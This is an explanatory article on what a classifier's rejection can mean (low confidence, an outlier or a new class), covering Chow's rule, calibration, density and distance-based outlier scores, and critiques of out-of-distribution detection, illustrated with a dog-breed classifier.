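# What a classifier's rejection means: low confidence, an outlier or a new class

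## What a rejection is and what it can mean

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a set of medical measurements, to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier always picks a class, even for an input that resembles nothing in its training data. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to give a label, which researchers call rejection or abstention. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces the idea to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. It describes the need as greatest in areas such as medical diagnosis and engineering, where a wrong label can do serious harm.

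Most classifiers that can reject inputs return the same "reject" whatever the cause. The input may lie between two classes, look unlike the training data, or belong to a class missing from the classifier's list. These causes are easy to confuse, and more than one can apply to the same input.

### From scores to a label or a rejection

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, explains rejection with a classifier for dog breeds whose list holds four labels: husky, Labrador, dachshund and retriever. Its developers train it on photographs that already carry the right label. For a new photograph it computes one raw score per breed, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the four raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

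p(breed k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4)]

Suppose a clear picture of a Labrador gets a raw score of 5 for Labrador, 2 for retriever and 0 for each of the other two breeds. The shares are then 0.94 for Labrador, 0.05 for retriever and less than 0.01 for each of the others. The breed with the largest share becomes the label, and that share is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.94 are right.

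The rejector is the part of the system that decides whether to reject an input. In its simplest form, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, it rejects an input if the largest class probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the clear Labrador gets its label. A second dog has raw scores of 3 for Labrador, 2.9 for retriever and 0 for the other two breeds. Its two largest probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, so the system rejects it. The formula reserves no probability for "none of these", so the four breed probabilities for a photograph of a cat also add up to 1.

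A rejector doesn't have to use these scores, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe two other designs. One is a filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier sees it. The other is a single model trained with "reject" as an extra class. The design limits which causes a rejector can detect. A filter placed before the classifier has no class scores, so it typically catches unusual inputs and seldom ambiguous ones.

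### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC

Suppose the breed classifier receives 1,000 photographs, labels 800 and rejects 200. Its coverage, the share of inputs that get a label, is 80%. If 40 of the 800 labels are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate on the inputs it labeled, is 5%.

To judge the 200 rejections, a tester has to look at the labels the classifier would otherwise have given. If 80 of them would have been wrong and 120 right, the system made 80 true rejects and 120 false rejects, in the terms Hendrickx and colleagues use. Without the reject option, it would have made 120 errors in 1,000, a rate of 12%. The reject option lowered the error rate, but the system lost 120 correct answers.

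A higher threshold usually lowers both the selective risk and the coverage. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two common ways to balance the two. A developer can set a maximum risk and label as many inputs as possible within it, or set the coverage and minimize the risk.

Neither number shows why the classifier rejected a dog. The 80 true rejects could be dogs that resemble two breeds, dogs in unusual surroundings or dogs of a breed outside the list. Rejecting a dog of an unlisted breed always counts as a true reject, whatever the cause, because every available label is wrong.

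AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose an outlier score, which rises as an input becomes less like the training data, is used to separate photographs of unlisted breeds from photographs of listed ones. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if one photograph is drawn at random from each group, the unlisted breed has the higher score about nine times out of ten. A score that ranked the photographs at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

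An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that related research fields compare different groups. Researchers studying misclassification compare correctly labelled inputs with mislabelled ones, while those studying out-of-distribution detection compare inputs that resemble the training data with outliers, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The second test therefore rewards a method for accepting a photograph that resembles the training data, even if the classifier mislabels it.

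### Three readings of the same output

The breed classifier might reject three photographs and show the user the same result, "reject", for each. The first shows a dog the size of a retriever with the coat colour of a Labrador. The second shows a dachshund in snow, but the developers took all their training pictures in summer. The third shows an Alaskan malamute, a breed that isn't on the classifier's list.

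Low confidence explains the first rejection. It describes this particular classifier's score, so if the developers retrain the system, its confidence may rise above the threshold for the same photograph.

The dachshund is an outlier, an input unlike the training data, whatever its true class. This depends only on the photograph and the training set, so it holds even if nobody has built a classifier yet. Schuster points out that finding an outlier typically takes no labels, so one can tell the snow picture from the summer pictures without knowing any breeds. Finding the ambiguous dog takes the labels, and often the trained model as well. Being an outlier is also a matter of degree. A light frost on the grass would hardly count, but a blizzard surely would. Jaeger and colleagues consider the choice of dividing line highly subjective when only the conditions have changed.

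The malamute belongs to a new class, a real category with no labelled examples in training. Its photograph may still look ordinary, because the class is new only in that its label was missing from training. Whether a class is new also depends on how the list of labels was drawn up. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown kinds of ape that were not in its training pictures. Those apes belong to a known class, because "ape" is still the right answer. If the labels were species, the same pictures would belong to new classes. A real cross between a Labrador and a retriever raises a similar problem, because some people would put it between two known classes and others would count it as a separate breed.

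More than one reading can apply to the same rejection, because the readings concern different things. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats a change of category (semantic shift) and a change of conditions (covariate shift) as separate axes. The table below is similar, but its second axis is overall distance from the training data.

| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
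|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | A Labrador on a summer lawn; also the dog that could be a Labrador or a retriever | A dachshund in snow |
| **New class** | A malamute on a summer lawn, which looks much like a husky | A cat |

Confidence has no row or column because it can be high or low in any of the four cells. The dog that could be either breed belongs in the top left cell, and only its score is unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared similarly ambiguous images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with images of new classes. Human annotators had found more than one correct label for each ambiguous image. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

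In the top right cell, the correct label is on the list, but the classifier may miss it. Lynch and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier on *Spawrious*, a benchmark of computer-generated dog pictures, and found that it most often mistook dachshunds in snow for Labradors. Snow was the most common background in the Labrador training pictures, and they suspect that the classifier relied on it. However, rejecting every input in this cell would also discard correct labels. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system that identifies sleep stages and was trained only on data from adults. It was right for 77.7% of the adult data and 66.8% of the children's data. An added outlier filter rejected most of the children's data, including many inputs that the system had labelled correctly.

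The bottom-left cell is the hardest for a rejector. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance measure to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The measure used the network's internal features, and training on those three classes had not required features that separate dogs from cats, though any person can tell them apart. Whether an input counts as near or far therefore depends on which features are used to measure the distance. A classifier may label a malamute "husky" with high confidence and so not reject the photograph.

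An input far from the training data doesn't always get a low confidence score either. Li and colleagues note that a classifier for cats and dogs can confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

Most of the literature on the reject option works with two types. Ambiguity rejection happens when two or more known classes are plausible, and novelty rejection happens when the input is too unlike the training data. Dubuisson and Masson (1993) also used the term "ambiguity rejection" but called the second type "distance rejection". Mouchère and Anquetil (2006) called the first type "confusion rejection". Schuster, who cites both papers, calls the second type "outlier abstention".

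*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, while others also use it for changes of style or context in classes the system already has. Two papers on out-of-distribution detection may therefore be about different rows of the table.

Hendrickx and colleagues give the two types a mathematical footing. For a prediction with squared error, the expected error at an input x splits into three parts:

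expected error at x = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of true answers among inputs that look identical to the system. Bias is a systematic gap between the average prediction and the average true answer. It arises, for example, when a model can draw only straight boundaries and the real one is curved. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set. High noise or high bias justifies ambiguity rejection. High variance justifies novelty rejection, because in a region without training examples the prediction depends heavily on which data the developers collected.

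The survey describes the two scenarios as mutually exclusive, which seems too strong. The formula adds three parts together, and two of them can be large at once. A dog that could be a Labrador or a retriever, photographed in a blizzard, would fit both scenarios. Hendrickx and colleagues themselves allow for rejectors that overlap and disagree about the type of rejection, and they recommend ranking the rejectors by importance in that case.

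Novelty rejection also covers very different kinds of input. The survey's examples include patients with a rare disease, sensors that break in unforeseen ways, deliberate attacks and classes that appear only after training. These differences don't matter for rejection itself, because rejecting any of these inputs avoids a wrong label. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that novelty rejection methods therefore don't prioritise distinguishing novel classes from outliers. The distinction does matter in class-incremental learning, where a system has to detect new classes during use and learn to recognise them. Such a system should add a new label after seeing a series of malamutes, but not after seeing a photograph with a thumb over the lens.

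People who handle rejected inputs also need to know the reason, because each reason calls for a different response. For the dog between Labrador and retriever, they need more information about that dog, perhaps a second photograph or a vet's opinion. The dachshund points to a gap in the training data, and Schuster suggests retraining on pictures from different seasons. Some unusual inputs don't merit retraining, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up the input and throwing it away as alternatives. Neither a better photograph nor more winter pictures of the four listed breeds would help with the malamute, because none of the four labels is right and somebody has to add a fifth.

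## Low confidence: when known classes compete

The breed classifier gave the dog's two most likely breeds probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, and rejected the dog because the larger one was below the threshold of 0.8. Chow showed in 1970 how to derive such a threshold from the penalties for a wrong label and for a rejection.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct label costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in these terms and take c to be below 0.5. For a given input, let p_k be the true probability that class k is the right one, given everything the system can observe. A system that answers k is wrong with probability 1 − p_k, so its options have these average costs:

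label k: p_k × 0 + (1 − p_k) × 1 = 1 − p_k

reject: c

The cheapest label is always the class with the largest probability. Giving that label costs no more than rejecting if 1 − max p_k ≤ c, which rearranges to Chow's rule:

label the input if max p_k ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise reject it

The rule takes the cheaper option for every single input, so no other rule has a lower average cost.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If a dog is a Labrador with probability 0.75 and a retriever with probability 0.25, labelling it "Labrador" has an expected loss of 0.25 and rejecting it has a loss of 0.2. The system should therefore reject it, even though the label would be right three times out of four. With c = 0.3, the same dog would be labelled "Labrador", so a rejection for low confidence depends on the loss assigned to rejection as well as on the dog.

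Setting c to 0.2 means that five rejections count as much as one error. The classifier that made 40 errors and 200 rejections in 1,000 photographs then has a total penalty of 40 + 200 × 0.2 = 80, against 120 if it had labelled everything. If c were 0.4, the two totals would be equal, and above that those 200 rejections would do more harm than good. With only two classes, the larger probability can't fall below 0.5, so a system with c above 0.5 would never reject anything.

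The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the largest probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train one yes-or-no classifier per class, weighting its errors so that "yes" means the class's probability is above 1 − c. The system rejects an input if every classifier outputs "no".

### Why known classes compete

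A largest probability of 0.75 can have several causes, and more training data would cure only some of them.

The classes may overlap. If three quarters of the dogs that could have produced a certain photograph are Labradors, 0.75 is the correct probability for Labrador. More training photographs would only make the estimate more precise. Hendrickx and colleagues note that overlap can also be seen as a lack of features, because the chosen measurements don't determine the class. A dog's weight or a DNA test might distinguish two breeds that look the same in a picture.

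Wrong labels in the training data can also look like overlap, though *Classification with Reject Option* lists them as a separate cause. If annotators labeled a quarter of the Labradors in some group "retriever", a classifier would learn that proportion as if the breeds were hard to tell apart. In this case, having a second person check the labels on the existing photographs helps more than adding new photographs with the same rate of mistakes.

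The type of model may also be too simple. This causes the bias in the error formula, which more examples don't remove. Such a model gives middling probabilities to dogs of an obvious breed if they fall close to a misplaced boundary, and further away it can give a high probability to the wrong breed. A more flexible model can fix this, but Hendrickx and colleagues warn that such models often need more data and fit accidental patterns more easily.

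Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested the effects of class overlap and model type separately. They measured how far a classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage falls short of an ideal system that rejects its own errors first. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, accuracy at a given coverage fell as the moons overlapped more. It was also lower on the photographs that human annotators disagreed about most in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. More flexible models came closer to the ideal on both the half-moons and real photographs.

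Too few training examples is the one cause of low confidence that more data can fix. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactness at Inference* that the size of the network limits how much the extra data can help. They fitted y = x² with small networks whose output was made of straight pieces joined at no more than 12 bends. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends, and going beyond 12 would have required a larger network. The experiment fitted a curve rather than separating classes, but a class boundary made of straight pieces has the same limit.

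Researchers call the uncertainty from overlap aleatoric, because more data would not remove it, and the uncertainty from a shortage of examples epistemic.

### The softmax score and calibration

Nobody knows the true probabilities in Chow's rule, so most systems use the largest softmax output instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would help if, for example, a classifier's confidence were too high for huskies and too low for dachshunds.

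The more common fix is calibration. To measure how much calibration a classifier needs, testers group its labels by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. The clear Labrador had raw scores of 5, 2, 0 and 0 and a confidence of 0.94. With T = 2, the scores become 2.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.72, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the image. A T below 1 raises confidence. Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training.

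Early work on calibration found that neural networks were overconfident, but more recent image classifiers can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% correctly, but its confidence was too low and its calibration error was 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.016, and reduced the error of an older design, the Vision Transformer, from 0.038 to 0.021. An underconfident classifier with an uncorrected threshold rejects many inputs that it would have labelled correctly. Poor calibration extends beyond these few designs, and *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark built on nearly 2,000 experiments, still describes modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated.

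Calibration gives the threshold its intended meaning but has much less effect on the order in which a system rejects inputs. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the same 200 photographs remain the least confident. Temperature scaling can reorder a few inputs when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks for CIFAR-100, it lowered the calibration error on each but left the distance from the ideal system largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which does change the order, brought the largest improvement.

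Calibration is also a property of groups. A set of photographs might all get a score of 0.75, even though the label is certain to be right for half of them and is right only half the time for the rest. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet with c = 0.2 the system rejects every photograph, at a loss of 0.2 each. With the true probabilities, it would label the easy half without loss and reject the rest, which halves the average loss. Rabanser and Papernot suggest detecting such differences by training a second model to predict whether the classifier's label is right. If that model does better than the classifier's own confidence, the ranking can still improve.

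### Confidence far from the training data

The guarantee of Chow's rule holds only if the probabilities are correct for the inputs the classifier receives. Developers usually check calibration on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If those photographs were taken in summer, a score of 0.9 for a dachshund in snow may not mean a 90% chance that the label is correct. The guarantee doesn't apply at all to a photograph of a cat, because its derivation assumes that one of the listed classes is correct.

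Even for known classes, calibration carries over poorly to changed conditions. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. This is probably because temperature scaling had raised EVA's confidence, which was too low on clean pictures, and accuracy then fell on the corrupted ones.

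The best-known result on distant inputs is a theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score follows a straight-line formula. Now multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α. Beyond some point αx stays in a single region, and the raw score of class k is

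s_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The lead of the top class over every other class then grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. With two classes and a lead equal to α, confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and above 0.9999 at α = 10. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region.

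A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1. Temperature scaling doesn't either, because it only divides the lead by a constant, and the lead keeps growing. Hein and colleagues attributed the problem to the network's architecture. They proved that in a different kind of network, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, all classes become almost equally probable far from those examples.

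The theorem concerns inputs that move off to infinity, so it doesn't apply directly to real photographs, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and the results measured on them are less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test pictures, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Confidence separated the house numbers from the CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.85. Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on noise images, which are obvious outliers. Its average confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on the ordinary-looking pictures of new classes in CIFAR-100.

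Later work has narrowed the theorem's scope. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class to a ReLU network of this kind can remove the effect, because the extra class eventually dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the training data.

Many current networks use units other than ReLU, or include layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range. Changing the units alone doesn't help much. Rocha and colleagues tested GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, and 14 of 15 small networks still produced outputs that grew without limit in both directions. Layer normalisation has a larger effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single such layer keeps the expected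 output of an infinitely wide trained network within a fixed bound, however distant the input. Their proof and experiments cover networks that predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph, so they don't establish how a classifier's confidence behaves. Even if a classifier's raw scores were bounded, its confidence could still be high. With four classes and raw scores between −5 and 5, it can exceed 0.999.

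There is also evidence that confidence often falls. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is each class's share of the training data. If the four breeds were equally common, the predictions would drift towards 0.25 for each, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject the cat photograph. But if nine out of ten training pictures showed Labradors, the prediction for "Labrador" would drift towards 0.9, and the system would confidently label the cat a Labrador.

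Rocha and colleagues accept this finding and limit their own claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict numbers and lack normalisation. One of their reasons is that softmax outputs can't grow without limit. This is true but doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which is about outputs that approach 1. The theorem still holds for plain ReLU classifiers. It can no longer be assumed to apply to current models with normalisation, though the newer results don't guarantee low confidence on an unfamiliar input.

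### What a low or a high score can establish

A low score means that the classifier divided its probability among several known classes. If the classifier is well calibrated and the input resembles the training data, the label it would have given also had a substantial risk of being wrong. Finding out why requires information beyond the score, such as labels from several people for the same photograph. If the people disagree, the classes probably overlap in that picture. If they all immediately answer "Labrador", the problem is more likely in the model or its training data.

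Without separate evidence that the input is familiar, a low score doesn't even show that two known classes are plausible. A photograph unlike the training data also gets a low score if the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes. Someone may also have lowered the score on purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a model's operator can manipulate its uncertainty to deny service to chosen people while overall accuracy stays high. Rabanser's proposed defence includes a calibration audit, which can expose labels that are right far more often than their scores imply.

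A high score from a calibrated classifier is good evidence for the label if the input is like the training data. Some rejection rules add an outlier score because a high classifier score doesn't reliably show that the input meets this condition. If the classifier confidently labels a malamute "husky", people who review only the rejected photographs will never see the mistake.

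## Outliers: when the input is unlike the training data

A classifier can be confident about an input that fits no known class, so detecting such inputs requires a separate measure of how unusual they are. According to *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012), Dubuisson and Masson's distance rejection was the first method to reject outliers by setting a threshold on the density of the data, and they kept this test separate from Chow's test for ambiguity.

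### Rejecting by density

Density measures how thickly examples cluster around a point. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, give the rule for M known classes:

f(x) = P(1) × f(x | 1) + ... + P(M) × f(x | M)

reject x as an outlier if f(x) < C

Here P(k) is the share of inputs that belong to class k, f(x | k) is the density of that class at x, and C is a threshold that the developer chooses.

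Suppose a classifier tells huskies from Labradors by weight alone. The two breeds are equally common, and their weights follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves centred on 22 kg for huskies and 30 kg for Labradors, each with a standard deviation of 2 kg. The classifier accepts an input only if its confidence is at least 0.8 and the density at that weight is at least 0.01 per kilogram.

| Weight | Density | Probability of husky | Probability of Labrador | Result |
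|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 kg | 0.100 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | "Husky" |
| 26 kg | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ambiguity rejection |
| 42 kg | 0.0000000015 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 | Novelty rejection |

The 42 kg dog easily passes Chow's test. It is much heavier than a typical Labrador, but a husky of that weight would be even rarer, and the probabilities of the two breeds must add up to 1, so Labrador gets a high probability. The 26 kg dog passes the density test because a fair number of dogs of both breeds weigh about that much.

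Le Capitaine and Frélicot find the two types of rejection easier to tell apart with class scores that don't have to add up to 1. One of their examples is a / (a + d²), where d is the distance to the centre of the class and a is a constant. With a = 4 and distances in standard deviations, the 26 kg dog scores 0.5 for both breeds, and two middling scores like these suggest ambiguity. The 42 kg dog scores 0.04 for husky and 0.1 for Labrador, which suggests an outlier because both scores are low.

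The density threshold also has a cost. At 0.01 the system rejects every dog below 17.7 kg or above 34.3 kg, which includes about 1.6% of ordinary huskies and Labradors. Boatas and colleagues show that, within a chosen region, such a threshold has the same effect as adding an extra class whose members are spread evenly over the region. If the region has volume V, the extra class makes up this share of all inputs:

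C / (1/V + C)

For weights between 0 and 100 kg, a threshold of 0.01 is therefore right if half of all dogs are outliers. A developer who expects only 5% should lower it to about 0.0005, which moves the upper limit to 36.5 kg. Any choice of density threshold implies an assumption about the outliers.

### What "far" means

Density is hard to estimate for photographs because they have thousands of pixel values. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) note in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that even mixtures of Gaussians are hard to fit reliably in many dimensions. Most outlier scores for neural networks therefore use features, the numbers a trained network computes just before its raw class scores. Let z be the features of input x.

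The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features:

outlier score = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The vector μ_k is the average of the features in class k, and the matrix Σ records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average, which gives 4 for the 26 kg dog and 36 for the 42 kg dog. "Far" here means many standard deviations from every class average. With several features, a gap from the class average adds more to the score in a direction where the known classes vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a gap of 10 adds 100 to the score in the first feature and 1 in the second.

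Each class needs its own average because a single Gaussian fitted to all the dogs would be centred on 26 kg. The dog between the two breeds would then look like the most typical dog.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

outlier score = ‖z − z_(k)‖

This avoids the assumption that the data are Gaussian, as *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) points out. "Far" means few training examples lie nearby, whatever shape the classes have. A k greater than 1 reduces the effect of stray examples. If the training data contain one 41 kg Labrador, the 42 kg dog is only 1 kg from its nearest neighbour, but its tenth-nearest neighbour is probably several kilograms away.

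One-class models ignore the labels and learn one description of the whole training set. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the examples. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate an input from the rest. Outliers usually need fewer. Deep SVDD trains a network g to place the training examples close to a fixed centre c, and its outlier score is the squared distance from that centre, ‖g(x) − c‖². These models need no classes, so they also suit systems that don't classify. For example, *AP-OOD* (2026) compares Deep SVDD with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on a network that summarises text.

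Another family reads the score from the network's outputs. Low confidence is the simplest choice. The energy score uses the raw scores s_1 to s_K before the softmax:

outlier score = −log[exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_K)]

The clear Labrador, with raw scores of 5, 2, 0 and 0, has an energy score of −5.06. A photograph with raw scores of 1, −2, −4 and −4 has the same confidence of 0.94, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but its energy score is −1.06. ODIN, a related method, divides the raw scores by a temperature and slightly alters the input before computing the confidence. All these methods treat an input as "far" from the training data if the network's output shows little evidence for any known class, without measuring an actual distance.

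The choice of features can matter as much as the scoring formula. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain, such as X-rays. Training for classification suppresses the feature directions that would reveal a change of domain, which makes both distance scores and output scores less sensitive to one. The paper's remedy is to train the classifier to imitate part of the features of DINOv2, a network trained on a broad range of images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known-class inputs, this cut the share of other-domain outliers that a Mahalanobis score missed from 25.6% to 13.9%. Detection with DINOv2's own features missed only 1.1% of these outliers, but it missed 81.2% of outliers from the same domain as the training data.

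In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 pictures that have one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels but show something none of those labels covers, such as an aquarium fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". They tried 21 outlier scores on eight image classifiers, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of known-class pictures. The best combination, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on a network called DINOv3, still missed 64.4% of the outliers. Variants of this distance came first on six of the eight classifiers, but only narrowly.

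Miss rates are much lower on easier test sets. With EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, the best score missed 1.2% of a set of plant pictures, 16.9% of NINCO (an older set of new-class pictures) and 65.0% of the 655 mislabelled pictures. These are best-case figures, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score separately for each set. EVA02-L's 18.8% miss rate on another set, ImageNet-OOD, is probably also too low, because those pictures come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which the network had already trained.

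### What can lie behind a high outlier score

The 42 kg dog could have several explanations:

- The scale is faulty and reads 12 kg too high.
- The dog is a very overweight Labrador, an unusual example of a known class.
- Labradors have grown heavier since the developers collected the training data, which is known as drift.
- The owner pressed on the scale to get a rejection.
- The dog is a Bernese mountain dog, a new class for this system.

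The outlier score depends only on the number 42, so it is the same in all five cases, and a better formula couldn't tell them apart. Somebody has to weigh the dog again, check the recent records or look at the animal. A photograph contains more information than a weight, and a dirty lens changes it in different ways than an unfamiliar breed does. But the outlier score reduces that information to one number, so two very different pictures can get the same score.

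Knowing where an outlier lies can narrow down its cause, if people know beforehand what each region means. Boatas and colleagues wanted to detect worn catalytic converters in cars. Because ageing a converter on a test bench is expensive, they had measurements from only two, a fresh one and one worn to the legal emission limit. Ordinary distance rejection returned the same result for a partly worn converter, which is still good, as for a severely worn one, which is not. They knew that measurements from partly worn converters would lie between the two known groups, and those from severely worn ones beyond the group at the legal limit, so they gave each area its own rejection. This worked with four features and two well-separated groups. They warn that drawing such areas becomes difficult with many features, and they had not yet measured the rate of false alarms.

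Boatas and colleagues also suggest judging a sequence of measurements, because a converter can take more than 80,000 km to age. A sequence also helps detect drift, since a steady rise in Labradors' weights over several years is much stronger evidence than one heavy dog. Deciding whether a group of outliers forms a new class also takes more than one input.

In *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification*, Bramantyo, Faridi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sorts photographs of meat into four classes, by whether the meat is fresh or spoiled and packaged or unpackaged. When preparing the data, they set aside 800 irrelevant pictures, such as empty trays and cutting boards, as outliers. They kept pictures with glare, a partly hidden product or borderline freshness in the known classes, because these still show meat and have a correct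 label.

The system doesn't make this distinction. It returns "No Result" whenever its confidence is below a threshold, whether the image shows an empty tray or a steak under glaring plastic film. The user should point the camera at some meat in the first case and tilt the package in the second.

Across five classifiers and three output scores, the AUROC for separating irrelevant pictures from ordinary test pictures ranged from 0.927 to 0.999. The least accurate classifier, ViT-B/16, had some of the best values, so accuracy on known classes was a poor guide to this separation. But most of the ordinary pictures were easy, and every classifier labelled at least 94% of them correctly. The AUROCs therefore don't show how well a score would separate an empty tray from a steak with glare. That is probably harder, since *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes existing detectors' difficulty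 in telling outliers from known-class inputs that the classifier mislabels as an overlooked weakness.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues object to the whole practice of finding outliers with a classifier trained only on known classes. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what people want to know. Their example for distance scores is the network whose features mixed up dogs and cats. For output scores, they trained a small network on cars and trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

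Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error any feature-based score could avoid. For several ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both known-class pictures and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers to train on. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

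A larger part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers in question. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on a set of nature photographs, so a developer who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't tell which directions to keep.

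Output scores did poorly as well. Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known-class pictures also accepted 66.5% of the outliers. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted about 95% of the examples from the SNLI data set and 83% to 88% of those from QNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of the accepted examples correctly. Researchers disagree about whether such examples should count as outliers, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call outlier detection "notoriously ill-defined".

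Estimating the density directly doesn't escape the objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to

p(x | outlier) / p(x | known)

and the density of the known data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with known inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the correct density of the known data treats inputs far to the left as outliers too, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the known data far to the left simply ranks inputs from left to right, and reaches 0.92.

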